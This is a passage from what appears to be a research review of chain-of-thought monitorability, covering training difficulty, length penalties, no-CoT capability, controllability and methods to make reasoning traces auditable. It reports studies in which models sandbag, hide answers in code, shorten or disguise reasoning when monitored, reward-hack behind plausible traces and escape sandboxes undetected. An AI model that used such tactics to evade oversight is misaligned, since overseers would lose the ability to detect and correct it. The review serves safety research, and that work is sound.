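OpenAI took trained models and varied how much they reasoned on each task. Xiong and colleagues trained separate models with different token limits, then tested them all with the same limit of 8,192 tokens. Both findings would hold if a model trained with a long limit discloses less in the same amount of text than one trained with a short limit, but each discloses more when it writes more.

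Other experiments suggest that length helps when the extra words carry relevant information:

- In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded faithful reasoning lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words. Stating an influence takes space, so some growth is unsurprising.
- *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compared its own training method, which strengthens the connection between a model's reasoning and its output, with a reward for length. On a set of programming problems, with traces of equal average length, the monitor caught about a tenth as many cases after training for length. On safety tests, the length reward gave no improvement at all, while the other method improved monitorability and shortened the reasoning.
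- The length reward did help in two other settings of that study. In one it was competitive with the method for improving monitorability, and in the other it gave similar gains with considerably longer traces.

Rewarding length also produced long, repetitive traces on one task, where 179 of 800 rollouts did not finish after 50 training steps. These traces resemble the diffuse reasoning that Xiong and colleagues suspect, although their experiment allowed the model to write more without rewarding it for doing so.

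OpenAI's experiments with follow-up questions fit the same account. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a specific question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This generally improved monitoring because the added text dealt with the property the monitor was looking for. The improvement was largest when the model had reasoned little the first time. It was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, so the reasoning contained useful evidence that the reply to the user did not.

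A token limit can also be too tight. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could damage monitorability, because such limits encourage models to reason less. Xiong and colleagues tested no limit below 4,096 tokens, which leaves room for several pages of reasoning, so their result does not support the much heavier compression that some length rewards produce.

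### Reinforcement learning at larger scale

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which were far larger than the Harvard experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues also saw an early rise in their small 1.5B and 4B models, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to models of that size or to the tests they used.

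These runs show that a large run can leave monitorability roughly intact on whatever problems OpenAI used. They did not compare difficulty mixes, so they don't show how an easier or harder set would have changed the result. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

In a separate experiment, OpenAI pretrained models of different sizes with amounts of computation spanning a factor of 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A small model reasoning at length could match a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model departed noticeably from the trend.

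A larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so two developers who train models of different sizes at a pass rate of 0.5 could end up with very different amounts of visible reasoning. Matching pass rates is therefore not enough to adapt a difficulty mix that worked for a 1.5B model to a larger one.

Other studies find that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that plain GRPO reduced hallucinations in the final answers of small reasoning models but increased them in the reasoning, which did not affect the reward. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the reasoning of models that handle images and text often became less faithful during training, and that more varied training data did not prevent this.

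These studies measure whether the reasoning is consistent with the evidence or the answer, while Xiong and colleagues mostly measure whether it mentions a hint. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Newer evidence is also less reassuring than OpenAI's 2025 result. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models become more intelligent.

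### Harder test questions

How easily a model can be monitored also depends on the difficulty of the question it is answering, separately from the problems it trained on. Xiong and colleagues tested two models on three sizes of logic puzzle from the ZebraLogic benchmark, where larger puzzles take more computation to solve. Both models became harder to monitor as the puzzles grew. They were also harder to monitor on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on easier college science questions.

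Xiong and colleagues suggest that on easier questions a model can work out the answer in writing, so the trace explains the answer. When a question is too hard for the model, it may rely on the hint without saying so. The scoring problem is another possible explanation, because a model that is guessing will pick the hinted answer by chance more often, and the scoring counts those matches as influences the monitor missed. The ZebraLogic comparison is the better of the two because its puzzles are all of one type, whereas the science questions come from different benchmarks.

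Neither comparison contradicts the idea that a problem can be hard enough to force a model to write out its reasoning. That idea applies when the model has to work out the answer itself. In a hint test, the prompt supplies an answer, so a model that can't solve the puzzle can adopt the hint without doing the work.

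## When a problem is hard enough to force reasoning into the open

Xiong and colleagues found that training on hard problems left a small model's traces less useful to a monitor. But hard problems could also help a monitor, because a model can work out only a little without writing. On an easy problem, the model may have the answer before it starts writing, and the trace may play no part in reaching it. If the problem is long enough, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

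### Why a long computation passes through the trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token back in.

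Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation where each step depends on the one before. Without writing anything, the model can complete at most 80 steps. A calculation of 200 steps takes at least three passes through the layers, so the model must write at least two tokens between them. Real layers don't match steps this neatly, but any model with a fixed number of layers has some such limit, and it has to use the trace as working memory for calculations that exceed it.

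Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand what the model writes there. This is because models learn from human text to use words roughly as people do. The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee it, and a model could still give tokens private meanings.

A model may also think out loud when it doesn't need to. In an extreme case, QwQ-32B-Preview used 901 tokens to add 2 and 3. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, and consider it a less robust basis for monitoring than necessity. A length penalty could remove the propensity, and so could the model's awareness that someone is reading its reasoning. They also say it is unclear how much of monitors' past success came from necessity and how much from propensity.

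### Hard to solve and hard to solve silently

The argument concerns problems with many dependent steps, which are not the same as problems with low pass rates. Developers measure pass rates while the model is free to reason in writing. Whether the trace is necessary depends on a different number, the pass rate when the model must answer immediately. These invented figures show how the two can come apart:

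| Problem | Pass rate with a trace | Pass rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply two eight-digit numbers | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Recall an obscure date | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prove a long chain of results to reach a number | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A filter for hard problems would select the last two, although written reasoning doesn't help with the obscure date. It would reject the multiplication, which the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning. The necessity argument is therefore a reason to choose problems with a large gap between the two pass rates, many of which may count as easy in RLVR. Xiong and colleagues sorted problems by the ordinary pass rate, so their difficulty experiment doesn't directly test the argument.

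### Necessary for what?

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Emmons and colleagues argued that past monitoring failures had occurred on tasks where the model didn't need its reasoning trace and could use it to justify an answer it had already computed. They found that monitoring worked perfectly or almost perfectly when the task required a trace, even in an experiment on whether models could hide their reasoning about a particular topic.

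Bürger and colleagues object that a model can need its trace to reach the answer without needing to include the fact the monitor is checking for. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether the trace is necessary with four levels, each including the requirements of those before it. In their running example, a model diagnoses a patient and the monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

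| Level | What the model needs the trace for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could make the diagnosis without writing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in a single step afterwards |
| 2 | Processing the monitored fact | Age biases the written working and can't be added separately |
| 3.m | At least *m* consecutive tokens devoted mainly to that fact | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies |

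The number *m* can be chosen freely, and a higher *m* is a stricter requirement. Even at the last level, the trace need not mention age, because a model could in principle do the computation while writing unrelated tokens. But Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable once *m* is large enough, unless training has put pressure on the trace, the model can control it well, or the text is illegible. They think the experiment by Emmons and colleagues probably reached this level, which would explain its good results.

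*astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, makes the same point with an analogy. A person plotting a revolution can benefit from a notebook even if the secret police will read it, because they can record train schedules and the price of eggs without ever writing down the plan. A monitor reading the notebook would see reasoning that the plot depends on, but nothing incriminating.

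### Necessary traces that leave out the patient's sex

To test traces at Levels 1 and 2, Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that a model could rarely solve by guessing or without writing out its reasoning. In one dataset, the model must choose a diagnosis from 10 thyroid conditions, based on 22 facts about the patient. In another, it chooses from 48 possible diseases, and in a third, it identifies which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. A trace counted as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without one.

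Researchers removed one fact at a time from the prompt and measured how much less often the model answered correctly. As in the hint tests by Guan and colleagues, this drop gives the minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced. A monitorable model should cite the fact as a reason in at least that share of its reasoning traces.

Bürger and colleagues sampled two separate batches of 1,000 traces for each condition, which avoids most of the chance matches that can occur with Xiong and colleagues' four samples. Another language model classified each trace by whether it used the fact in its reasoning or only repeated it from the patient's record, and its labels matched human labels in 93–95% of cases.

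In the thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a record field about the thyroid hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never cited either, although the model could not have reached the diagnosis without them. Traces in the 48-disease dataset also left out the influence of age and sex far too often. In the Olympic dataset, traces mentioned the host city less often than it influenced answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

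The model may have done the hard part of the diagnosis in writing and then adjusted for sex internally at the end, which would be Level 1. To check, the researchers took traces written without the fact and found the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer. They inserted the fact into the prompt, kept the trace and the internal state behind it frozen, and made the model answer. If the model could apply the fact at the end, inserting it late should have changed the answer about as much as including it from the start.

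The change was only about 7% as large for sex and 14% as large for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above. A trace might give slightly more weight to one laboratory value when the patient is a woman, without linking the two. Bürger and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

These influences are moderate, the tasks are harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that cited every fact in every trace would get a perfect score. But an auditor checking a diagnostic system for sex bias would be looking for this sort of influence, and choosing harder cases would not have exposed it.

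### What Astra could hide and what it could not

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show a similar divide in a much larger model. In one test, the model worked on a software task while secretly solving an unrelated mathematics problem, and tried to hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it needed written reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

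In this test, the monitor had to detect that the model was doing unrelated mathematics. The model can't do that mathematics without devoting long stretches of text to it, which matches the strictest of the four levels. The monitor's task was also fairly easy, because it was told to look for irrelevant mathematics.

Sandbagging requires much less reasoning, since a model that knows the right answer can choose another. OpenAI instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to evade detection, a monitor reading their reasoning traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

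On a set of software tasks, the same monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. Astra probably needed written reasoning for much of the programming, but it didn't need to write down that it was holding back. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* disputes this with the notebook example. The software result supports the objection, because a task can require a lot of visible reasoning even when the decision to sabotage it requires almost none.

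Astra could also avoid disclosure by writing less. In another test, OpenAI instructed it to attack a planted target. A monitor reading only the reasoning detected every successful attack until OpenAI told the model that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks came with no reasoning, even at the highest effort settings, although OpenAI had not asked it to hide anything. A monitor that also had access to the actions still caught every attack.

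### Necessary but hard to read

A model can need its reasoning trace to reach the answer even when the trace is of little use to a reader. Korbak and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on final answers does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable, and that traces could drift away from ordinary language as developers scale up this training. R1-Zero showed a mild form of this drift when it mixed English and Chinese in its traces.

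The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined how legible Astra's raw reasoning is. According to results OpenAI published, Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. Its reasoning is generally understandable but contains more unclear phrases. AISI expects some of these would make sense to a reader who knew the context.

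AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task. If this holds up, the reasoning may be hardest to read in the long tasks where the model depends on it most. But later turns differ from earlier ones in many ways, including how much context has built up, so the finding does not show that difficulty itself makes the reasoning harder to read.

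Some of Astra's reasoning is readable but uninformative. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but it makes Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

### How much a model can do without writing

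The necessity argument applies only to problems too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning. AISI measures this limit, called the model's no-CoT capability, with mathematics competition problems that the model must answer immediately. The result is a time horizon, based on how long a strong competition student would need for problems that the model solves half the time.

In results OpenAI published in September, AISI put the horizon at 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautioned that month that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. By December, AISI's estimate for Astra had risen to about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for any model it had tested earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

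OpenAI found the same trend in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Requiring an immediate answer prevents a model from moving its working into the final response or into the commands it sends to software tools. OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers reported that no-CoT capability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text, and lowering it is the central aim of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Developers who build better base models therefore also raise, as a side effect, how hard a problem must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. In December, draganover collected further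 evidence of this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) and urged all leading developers to publish their own figures.

Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. With recurrent depth, for example, a model runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If the 80-layer model from the earlier example ran half of its layers twice, it could complete 120 dependent steps before writing anything. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and that OpenAI considers the effect on monitorability minimal so far.

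According to the same review, Astra's general ability alone would predict a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, so something else must have contributed. That estimate is extrapolated from a few earlier models. Contamination could also explain some of the excess, although OpenAI's own tests make it unlikely that the whole increase is an artefact.

### Control over the trace

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, it may be able to control what that reasoning reveals. Researchers measure this ability, called chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, by giving the model instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters, and counting how often it complies. OpenAI's test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 such tasks.

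In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models scored only 0.1% to 15.4% on controlling their chains of thought. Larger models had more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten as a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. At the time, these results suggested that more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would make reasoning traces harder for models to manipulate.

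Astra reversed that pattern.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed in traces of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT horizon, September estimate (AISI) | not given | 3.6 min | 30.9 min |

The OpenAI and AISI percentages come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models. Pachocki and colleagues later reported more generally that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability.

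Trace length may explain part of the conflict with the OLMo result. Longer traces are harder to control, so a model whose reasoning grows during training could score lower without losing any skill. Astra's traces are comparatively short, but OpenAI compared it with Sol at roughly equal trace lengths, so length can't explain the difference between those two models. Whatever the cause, the effect of RLVR on a 7B model trained on mathematics did not predict its effect on Astra.

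Two examples from OpenAI show how a model's control over its written reasoning interacts with its need for that reasoning. When asked to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning on a physics question, Astra complied, but its calculation was still readable. In another test, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes no written steps, so Astra could fill its trace with anything. It probably had less freedom on the physics question because it needed to write out the calculation.

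AISI's December findings also suggest limits to this control. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

### The fall in Astra's monitorability

Astra was also harder to monitor in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI ran its standard suite, on which Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Astra scored below Sol at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed as traces grew longer.

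Most of the decline came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, many of them empty or nearly empty. On three of the tests (hidden side tasks, impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence), the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. We would expect this if Astra simply needed to write less.

The gap remained on two other tests. In one, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the rationale in its trace appeared independent of that opinion. This resembles the unmentioned influence of sex on the diagnoses in Bürger and colleagues' study, and longer reasoning did not fix it. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the information missing from the trace was available in the answers.

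OpenAI and its critics disagree about the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and reports that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability. *astra is hard to monitor* points out that the decline is concentrated in tests where a model would have a reason to hide its thinking. It also suggests that pretraining data may now include many descriptions of laboratories monitoring chains of thought. These explanations are compatible, because a model that needs fewer words has more freedom over which ones to leave out.

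AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening across models from different developers. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

When a trace contains little evidence, a monitor has to rely on actions. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the actions of models trying to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can access. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.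 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so difficulty also seems to help a monitor that watches actions.

### A threshold that moves with the model

Suppose a developer wants training problems that require written reasoning, and chooses competition problems that take a strong student about 15 minutes. By AISI's September estimates, Sol would fail most of these problems without writing, so its correct rollouts would usually depend on their traces. Its successor, Astra, would solve more than half of them with no trace, so written reasoning would often be optional for it.

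Matching the old model's ordinary pass rates would not correct this, and RLVR would reward correct answers equally whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. If the developer also penalises length, training will favour rollouts that omit the reasoning.

To keep the trace necessary, the developer would have to measure each new model's pass rate with reasoning switched off and select problems where that rate is close to zero. These problems would have to be longer than the ones used for the previous model, but short enough for the new model to solve in writing. The measurement can be misleading, because a model that has learned to reason in writing may perform unusually badly when forced to answer at once. Its low pass rate could then be due to the unfamiliar format rather than a need for the trace.

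Many tasks lie well beyond a 40-minute horizon. Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control, would probably require long planning, and that a transformer would have to do much of that planning in writing. But they leave open whether all serious harms need difficult reasoning. A project that takes days contains many small decisions, such as whether to weaken a test or skip a check, and a model may be able to make each one without writing anything about it.

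## Using the difficulty mix and its order to get auditable reasoning

A developer who wants auditable reasoning has to decide which difficulty levels to include in the training problems and in what order to present them. The order is easier to change, because reordering requires no new problems or changes to the reward. Many curricula, including the one for Nemotron 3 Nano, move from easier problems to harder ones.

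### Easy to hard, hard to easy, or at random

To isolate the effect of order, researchers have to train models on the same problems in different orders. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) did this with computer-generated problems, which let them grade difficulty by the amount of reasoning a problem requires instead of by pass rate. One set contains word problems in which each calculation uses the result of the one before. In another, the model has to combine many quantities at once. A third contains puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. These puzzles get harder as the number of characters increases.

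The researchers trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on lower difficulty levels and tested them on higher ones. The chained word problems had 1 to 5 steps in training and 6 to 18 in the test. The easy-to-hard schedule used one level in each phase of training and moved to harder levels in later phases. The standard run drew problems at random from all the training levels. Every run had the same number of updates and the phases were equally long, so the easy-to-hard and standard runs saw about the same mix of problems overall. Other schedules went from hard to easy or combined several levels in each phase.

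No schedule consistently outperformed random order. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models on the longest test problems, before and after training with GRPO.

| Model | Chains of 11 or more steps (%): untrained / random order / easy to hard | Combining 16 or more quantities (%): untrained / random order / easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 / 27 / 28 | 0 / 53 / 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44 / 87 / 87 | 10 / 87 / 85 |
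| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 / 28 / 30 | 51 / 59 / 58 |

In the most demanding comparison, Llama-3.2-1B on the problems with many quantities, the easy-first and random-order runs finished a point apart. Before training, the model solved 59% of the problems with up to six quantities but only 4–10% of those with seven to ten. Starting with the easy ones should help most here, because random order fills the early batches with problems the model can hardly ever solve. Some other comparisons are less informative: Qwen3-1.7B already solved at least 97% of the chained problems at every training level, so most of its groups would have given no training signal in any order.

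The training method mattered far more than the order of the problems. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on the harder levels, while imitating worked solutions sometimes made a model worse.

Order made no visible difference to response length either. Responses grew longer as problems needed more steps, but the spread of lengths was nearly the same under every schedule. Reordering the same problems is therefore unlikely to make traces longer or shorter, at least at this scale. Mordig and colleagues did not test whether the traces were faithful or easy to monitor. They also compared only the final models, and note that order might still affect how quickly a model learns.

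### Adaptive curricula change the mix as well

Some curricula do report gains. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, propose AdaRFT, which works much like a thermostat. Each problem has a fixed difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of 128 attempts that a 7-billion-parameter model failed. Training starts with a target difficulty of 0. At each step, AdaRFT picks the 1,024 problems closest to the target, trains on them, and then moves the target according to the average reward R:

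new target = old target + 50 × tanh(2 × (R − 0.5))

The tanh function keeps the change between −50 and +50, and the target stays between the lowest and highest scores. The target rises by about 27 points if the model solves 80% of a batch, stays the same at 50%, and falls by about 10 points at 40%.

The researchers trained two models with PPO for about 100 steps on each of three sets of 10,000 competition problems. They compared AdaRFT with plain PPO, with PPO on problems whose pass rates were between 10% and 90%, and with a fixed schedule that raised difficulty at a steady rate. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

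| Model and training set | Plain PPO | Filtered problems | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mostly hard | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| 1.5B, evenly spread | 37.2 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| 1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| 7B, mostly hard | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 7B, evenly spread | 44.7 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 45.9 |

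AdaRFT scored highest in every row, beating plain PPO by 0.7 to 3.9 points. But the fixed schedule, which also goes from easy to hard, scored 0.2 points below plain PPO on average. The comparison is cleanest on the evenly spread sets, where the fixed schedule uses roughly the same mix of problems as random sampling. Its scores there barely differ from plain PPO's. This agrees with Mordig and colleagues' result and suggests that AdaRFT gains from something other than presenting easy problems first.

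That something is probably the mix of problems. Over 100 steps, plain PPO draws each of the 10,000 problems about ten times. AdaRFT keeps choosing problems the model solves about half the time, so it can use some far more often and never reach others. It therefore changes both the mix and the order, and resembles the online filters of Bae and colleagues more than a fixed curriculum.

AdaRFT also learned faster. Plain PPO needed 13 to 43 extra steps to match the accuracy AdaRFT had reached by step 40 or 60. The fixed schedule sometimes sped up learning too. On the mostly hard set, the 1.5B model needed 16 extra steps with the schedule and 43 without it. But on the mostly easy set, the schedule slowed the same model down.

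These experiments measured accuracy and training time, so they give no direct evidence about auditing. An adaptive difficulty target might still protect against the poor monitorability that Xiong and colleagues found after training only on hard problems, because the target would fall as soon as the model began to fail too often. But it cannot fall below the easiest problems in the set, so it would not help if every problem is too hard.

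### Dividing problems between imitation and reinforcement

A developer can also use difficulty to decide which training method to use on each problem. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeReason*, had a 4-billion-parameter model rate the difficulty of science and general reasoning problems from 1 to 5. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate worked solutions to the problems rated 1 to 3, then trained it with GRPO on those rated 4 or 5.

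On one dataset, this split averaged 43.8% across four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone reached 37.6%, imitation alone 41.8%, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning on randomly chosen problems 42.9%. Splitting by difficulty added 0.9 points over choosing problems at random, and more than half of that came from one benchmark, GPQA Diamond. The split also nearly separates mathematics from other subjects. Mathematics makes up 78% of the problems rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5, while the easier ones cover history, biology, business and other fields, so the gain could come from reserving mathematics for reinforcement learning.

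Whether reinforcement learning shortened or lengthened responses depended partly on whether an imitation stage came first. After that stage, reinforcement learning shortened the responses, and those to what appear to be the hardest problems fell from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. When reinforcement learning began from the base model, responses started at about 1,200 tokens. Those to hard problems stayed as long or grew, while those to the easiest fell below 500. The same kind of training on hard problems can therefore shorten a wordy model's responses and lengthen a terse one's, so trace length is hard to predict from the difficulty mix alone.

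The solutions that a model imitates may matter more to an auditor than the difficulty split. Imitation trains the model on every word of the reasoning, so a developer could choose clear and complete solutions for the imitation stage. Hu and colleagues used a small instruction-tuned model to write their solutions, to avoid depending on a stronger one. They did not compare styles of solution.

### Length penalties and limits on drift

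Several methods change the trace more directly than any choice of problems does. The most common is a length penalty, which developers usually adopt to save computation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measured how much such a penalty hinders auditing in a large model, GPT-OSS-120B. A judging model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The study's monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

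After 200 training steps with the penalty, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. On GPQA, the score fell by about 8% while the average trace shrank by about two-thirds, from 71 sentences to 24. However, a judge that reads only the trace and the output can miss an influence that the trace never mentions, so the actual loss could be larger than the drop in score.

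Another indirect method is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which some versions of GRPO include. Traces can still be misleading under this penalty, even though the starting model reasons in ordinary language. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found this in open models that learned to hack their training tasks. Models trained with the penalty hacked while their traces described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, though they showed less emergent misalignment (broader bad behaviour that develops after a model learns to hack) than models trained without it.

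This is probably because the penalty adds up over every token that becomes less typical of the starting model. A hack may change only a few lines of code, whereas an honest account of it would change much of the reasoning. The model can then earn the reward with the smallest penalty by keeping the old reasoning and changing the code. The resulting traces are fluent and familiar, but they mislead anyone who relies on them.

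### Rewarding traces that predict the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes a reward for traces that carry information about what the model does next. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. Training then compares how probable each output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

reward = [log(probability after its own trace) − log(average probability after all the traces)] / length of the output

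Suppose a model writes four traces for a question with a one-token answer. It answers B with probability 0.8 after the first trace and 0.1 after each of the others, an average of 0.275. The first trace gets a reward of log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07, for the answer B. If B were equally probable after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing new about the answer from reading the trace.

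Two additions keep the model from exploiting this reward. The first caps rewards in the top quarter of each group, so training concentrates on the least informative traces. The second penalises changes in what the model does after a given trace. Without it, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code, like the "vm" shorthand in the earlier example, in which harmless words signal particular outputs.

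The study tested the method on models whose earlier training had damaged their reasoning traces. For the model with compressed reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24%. The study reports no loss of accuracy on AIME or MMLU-Pro.

A harder test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. It hacked 86.3% of the tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. After the new training, the model hacked 26.6% of the tasks and solved 48.6% properly, up from 11.2%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other programs. When the researchers left out the term that discourages private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other programs, and the model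 solved far fewer tasks properly.

The improvement comes partly from the model revealing behaviour it already had, and partly from its switching to behaviour it can describe openly in its trace. On the coding tasks, most of the gain came from switching. Switching is good for safety, but it means that a higher score does not by itself show that a model has become more candid about the same actions.

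The method also helped models that nobody had damaged on purpose. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a 7B model's reasoning and predicted whether the final response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose by 5 to 11 points.

How well this reward works may also depend on the difficulty mix. If a model gives the same short answer after every trace, all its traces predict that answer equally well and get the same reward. The model would then learn little from very easy problems, as it does under GRPO. Longer outputs, such as programs, vary even when correct, so this limitation should matter most for questions with short answers. The study did not test different difficulty mixes.

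### Training a model to report what influenced it

Hint tests can serve as training material as well as measurements. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* trains a model with the following steps:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the unhinted one.
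3. If the prediction is wrong, the trace counts as unfaithful. The original model rewrites it, for example to admit that the hint changed its answer, and gets up to ten tries to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

A model can't succeed by writing every time that the hint affected its answer, because the simulator would then make wrong predictions whenever the hint had no effect. The method does not penalize a model for following hints. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's donut was wrong and suggests that it wasn't. The model agrees with the user both before and after training. After training, however, it first argues for the opposite answer in its trace and then writes that it is deferring to the user's opinion.

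On four datasets, training GPT-OSS-120B this way raised the monitor's g-mean by 31 to 48 points. G-mean is the square root of the g-mean² used by Guan and colleagues, so the two can't be compared directly. On one set of logic questions, the monitor's true positive rate rose from 12% to 87% with a false positive rate below 3%, so g-mean² rose from about 0.12 to at least 0.84. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, perhaps because the training didn't reward correct answers.

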